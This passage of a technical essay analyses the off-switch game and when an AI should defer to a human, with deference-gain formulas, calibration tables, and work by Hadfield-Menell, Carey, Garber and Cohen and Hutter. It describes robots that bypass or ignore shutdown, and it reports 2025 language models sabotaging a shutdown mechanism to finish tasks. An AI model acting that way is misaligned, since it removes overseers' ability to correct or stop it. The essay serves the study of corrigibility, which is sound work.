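| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human allows the action | Payoff if the human presses the off switch |
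|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the human | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. Acting at once yields the mean, μ, on average. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best choice, is therefore

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(μ, 0).

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Waiting helps because the human's decision reveals the sign of U. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices.

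Suppose the robot's distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Then

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value. If μ is positive, subtracting it leaves σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ). If μ is negative, the robot's next best choice is to switch itself off, which yields zero, so there is nothing to subtract. One formula covers both cases:

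gain = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the gain is 0.083. The action has a 16% chance of being harmful, in which case it does 0.53 points of harm on average, and the human prevents that harm.

### What a wrong spread does

Asking takes people's time. Suppose it costs 0.01, and the correct spread is 1.

| Spread the robot uses | Expected gain at μ = 1 | Does it ask at μ = 1? | Values of μ at which it asks |
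|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00000001 | No | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.083 | Yes | −1.9 to 1.9 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | Yes | −8.6 to 8.6 |

If the errors of separately trained reward models had a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.96, the models' estimates would show a spread of 0.2. A robot that used this spread as its uncertainty would never ask a person about an action with an estimated value of μ = 1, although one in six such actions does harm.

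The spread of 3.6 matches the earlier example in which SGLD with a constant step size was 3.6 times too wide. A robot with this spread asks far too often. At μ = 5, the action has about one chance in 3.5 million of being harmful, but the robot estimates the gain from asking at 0.14. At μ = 1, the robot is right to ask, but it values the answer at 0.99 when the answer is worth 0.083.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The robot produced the most value when the spread of its beliefs equalled that of the true posterior, and unnecessary uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

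Calibration matters more here than for a review trigger, where adjusting the threshold can correct an error in scale. The robot compares its spread with μ and with the utility lost by asking, so the spread must be in units of utility too. The robot also needs a meaningful zero, which a reward model's raw score lacks because adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. It should therefore use the difference in utility between the action and doing nothing, and the training comparisons would have to include doing nothing as an option.

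### People who make mistakes

A system has less reason to defer when the human may choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) showed that five numbers determine whether the robot should ask, whatever the shape of its distribution over the action's utility. They are the probability that the action is good, its average utility when it is good and when it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. The gain from asking rather than acting at once is the expected harm the human correctly stops minus the expected benefit the human wrongly stops.

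With μ = 1 and σ = 1, a perfect human would prevent 0.083 points of harm and allow 1.083 points of benefit. If the human errs a fraction q of the time in both cases, the gain is

0.083(1 − q) − 1.083q.

With the 0.01 penalty for asking included, asking is worthwhile only if q is below about 6%. A robot with the inflated spread of 3.6 would ask even if people erred as much as 33% of the time. If they err 20% of the time, each question lowers the true expected utility by 0.16.

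People usually make more mistakes on close decisions than on obvious ones. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model this by adding random noise to the human's comparison. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of preferences between options. The robot uses them to learn a utility function with a Gaussian process, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. If the utility of doing nothing is fixed at zero and the noise has standard deviation s, their result reduces to

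gain = (σ²/τ)φ(μ/τ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/τ), where τ² = σ² + s².

With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the gain from deferring falls from 0.083 to 0.054 when the noise is 0.5, and to −0.02 when the noise is 1. If σ is zero, the first term is also zero, so a robot that is certain of the utility never gains by deferring to a fallible human.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that used only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to the posterior sometimes did, and they made similar decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that even approximate uncertainty is much better than none. However, all three approximations were reasonably good. A spread five times too small can lead to the same decision as no spread at all, as the table above shows.

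The way developers collect preferences could also weaken deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that raters who must choose between two answers they find incomparable may choose differently the next time. These raters look irrational to a system that expects consistent choices, so it has less reason to defer to them.

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a robot has code for deleting a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the robot knows which kind of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely:

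| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the person does best by stopping the code on version 1.0 and allowing it on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75. Bypassing the person is sometimes the best policy even though the robot's probabilities are exactly right, because the person would stop legacy code that works. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the robot defer less.

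### Deference that ends with learning

A robot's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. If μ stays at 1, the spread needs to fall only from 1 to 0.58 for the value of asking to drop below 0.01. That takes about three times as much evidence.

This is the starting point of an objection known as "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. The institute was responding to the research agenda of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game. The objection has four steps:

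1. The robot defers because people know something about their values that it doesn't.
2. It can learn much of this by observing them.
3. Once it has learned all it can, asking brings no new information, so it averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts on the result.
4. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown, so that it can act on what it will learn later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both calibration and what other information is available. The game also lasts only one round. Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that over several rounds,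 a robot that shuts down loses the chance to learn and act later.

Defenders of the approach reply that this loss of deference is harmless if the robot's beliefs are correct, because switching it off would then be a mistake by people's own standards. They also argue that a robot may take a very long time to learn everything it can, and would have reason to defer until then. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the robot's beliefs are wrong. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can specify a prior that leads to the right values given enough data.

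Rater bias could make a robot act when it should defer. Suppose rater bias adds 0.5 points to copied summaries, as in the earlier example, but they are worth −0.2 on reflection. After 60,000 comparisons, a reward model would estimate their value at 0.3, about 36 standard deviations above zero. A robot using that posterior would have no reason to ask, although someone with time to reflect would stop the action and save 0.2 points.

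### Errors the prior leaves out

A system can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It might ask people what colour they like, but it would have no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a similar failure. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The unknown θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ instead.

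The faulty robot has the correct probabilities for θ, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it always rates that action above the safe one. It therefore ignores both the human's advice and any instruction to shut down. The error loses 50 points in 5% of cases, an average of 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points that the best outcome in the game is worth. Carey notes that an incorrect prior can cause the same problem.

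If copies of a reward model share an error, the system is in the same position as this faulty robot, no matter how accurately the spread among the copies describes the remaining uncertainty.

Some errors do less damage. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reports that a robot whose model of human preferences included irrelevant features still earned more than one that obeyed every order. Carey discusses a test proposed in that paper, in which the robot first follows orders for a while and checks how well its model predicts them. This would catch some errors, but Carey argues that any errors the test missed would still leave the robot unsafe.

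For comparison, Carey considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. Even with a 10% chance of the sign error, the human can expect 0.9 points by recommending the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. The rule fails if the robot can bypass the switch. Some later proposals therefore make deference a goal in its own right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives shutdown instructions strict priority over every other task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of specially designed utilities can guarantee that an agent accepts correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game.

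### Pessimistic agents that ask for help

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent whose caution about new kinds of disaster survives learning. It keeps a full Bayesian posterior over models of the world, and it can ask a mentor, such as a person, to choose an action. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by posterior probability, and keep the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of the total.
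2. Find the plan with the best worst-case value among the models kept.
3. Draw a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from the posterior, and calculate the value of following that mentor in that world.
4. Ask the real mentor if this value exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

Suppose there are three world-models and two plans, with values from 0 to 1.

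| World-model | Posterior probability | Value of bold plan | Value of cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 7% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 3% | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.95, the agent keeps A and B. It prefers the cautious plan, whose worst case is 0.5, and asks the mentor only some of the time. With β at 0.98, it also keeps C, which gives both plans a worst case of zero, so it always asks the mentor.

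Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event that has never happened and that the agent's models can represent, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w. Here w is the prior probability of a "disaster model", which matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, no observation can favor the true model over this one. The agent therefore stays cautious about the event as it gets more data, even though it stops asking about almost everything else.

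The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and there is no practical algorithm for a rich set of models. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that most learning methods try every kind of behaviour to see what works, which is acceptable only if every mistake can be repaired. That work also relies on a supervisor whom the agent can ask for help.

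To replace the posterior in such an agent, training noise would have to produce models that fit all the data but disagree about cases outside it. It would also have to produce these models in roughly the right proportions, including the improbable ones. If w is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires β to be 0.99999999. Even with exact posterior samples, an ensemble of five would have a 0.0005% chance of containing a model with a probability of one in a million. A 95% chance would require an ensemble of about 3 million.

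More likely possibilities are easier to sample. In the earlier two-feature example, the exact posterior gave an 8% probability that a confident tone makes an answer worse. Five samples from that posterior would include this possibility about a third of the time, and 20 would include it about 80% of the time. But copies trained by SGD from the same starting weights would never include it, no matter how many we trained.

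### From these models to trained policies

Giving a reward model well-calibrated uncertainty would not by itself make a policy ask for help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if an agent can't learn more about its reward while acting, it can replace the distribution of possible rewards with its mean and behave identically. This applies to ordinary language-model training, where the policy receives one number for each answer and no human decision during the task reveals more about the reward. The reward model's variance affects the policy only if developers build it into training, for example as a penalty. A penalty teaches the policy to avoid uncertain answers, but not to refer them to a person.

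Developers could train a policy to follow the logic of the off-switch game by drawing a different reward function from the posterior for each training episode and letting the policy either act or ask. If it asked, a simulated person who knew that reward function would allow or stop the action, and the policy would lose 0.01 of reward. Over many episodes, acting would yield an average reward of μ and asking would yield E[max(U, 0)] − 0.01, so the policy would learn to ask when asking is better under the gain formula. Errors in the posterior's spread would also affect what the policy learns. For example, if the draws came from reward models with a spread of 0.2, the policy would learn to act without asking at μ = 1.

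A policy might also defer because training rewarded deference directly. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make a system reliably accept correction. Such a policy could defer even if its reward model's estimated uncertainty were zero, so its deference wouldn't be evidence that the estimate is well calibrated.

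Current training does not reliably produce deference of either kind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes tests in which several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message.

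These tests provide little evidence about the off-switch theorem, which concerns a robot that already aims to maximise human utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes giving an AI that aim as a difficult open problem. A reward model's uncertainty could help a system with that aim decide when to ask people, but a policy that had learned a different aim might have no reason to use that uncertainty.
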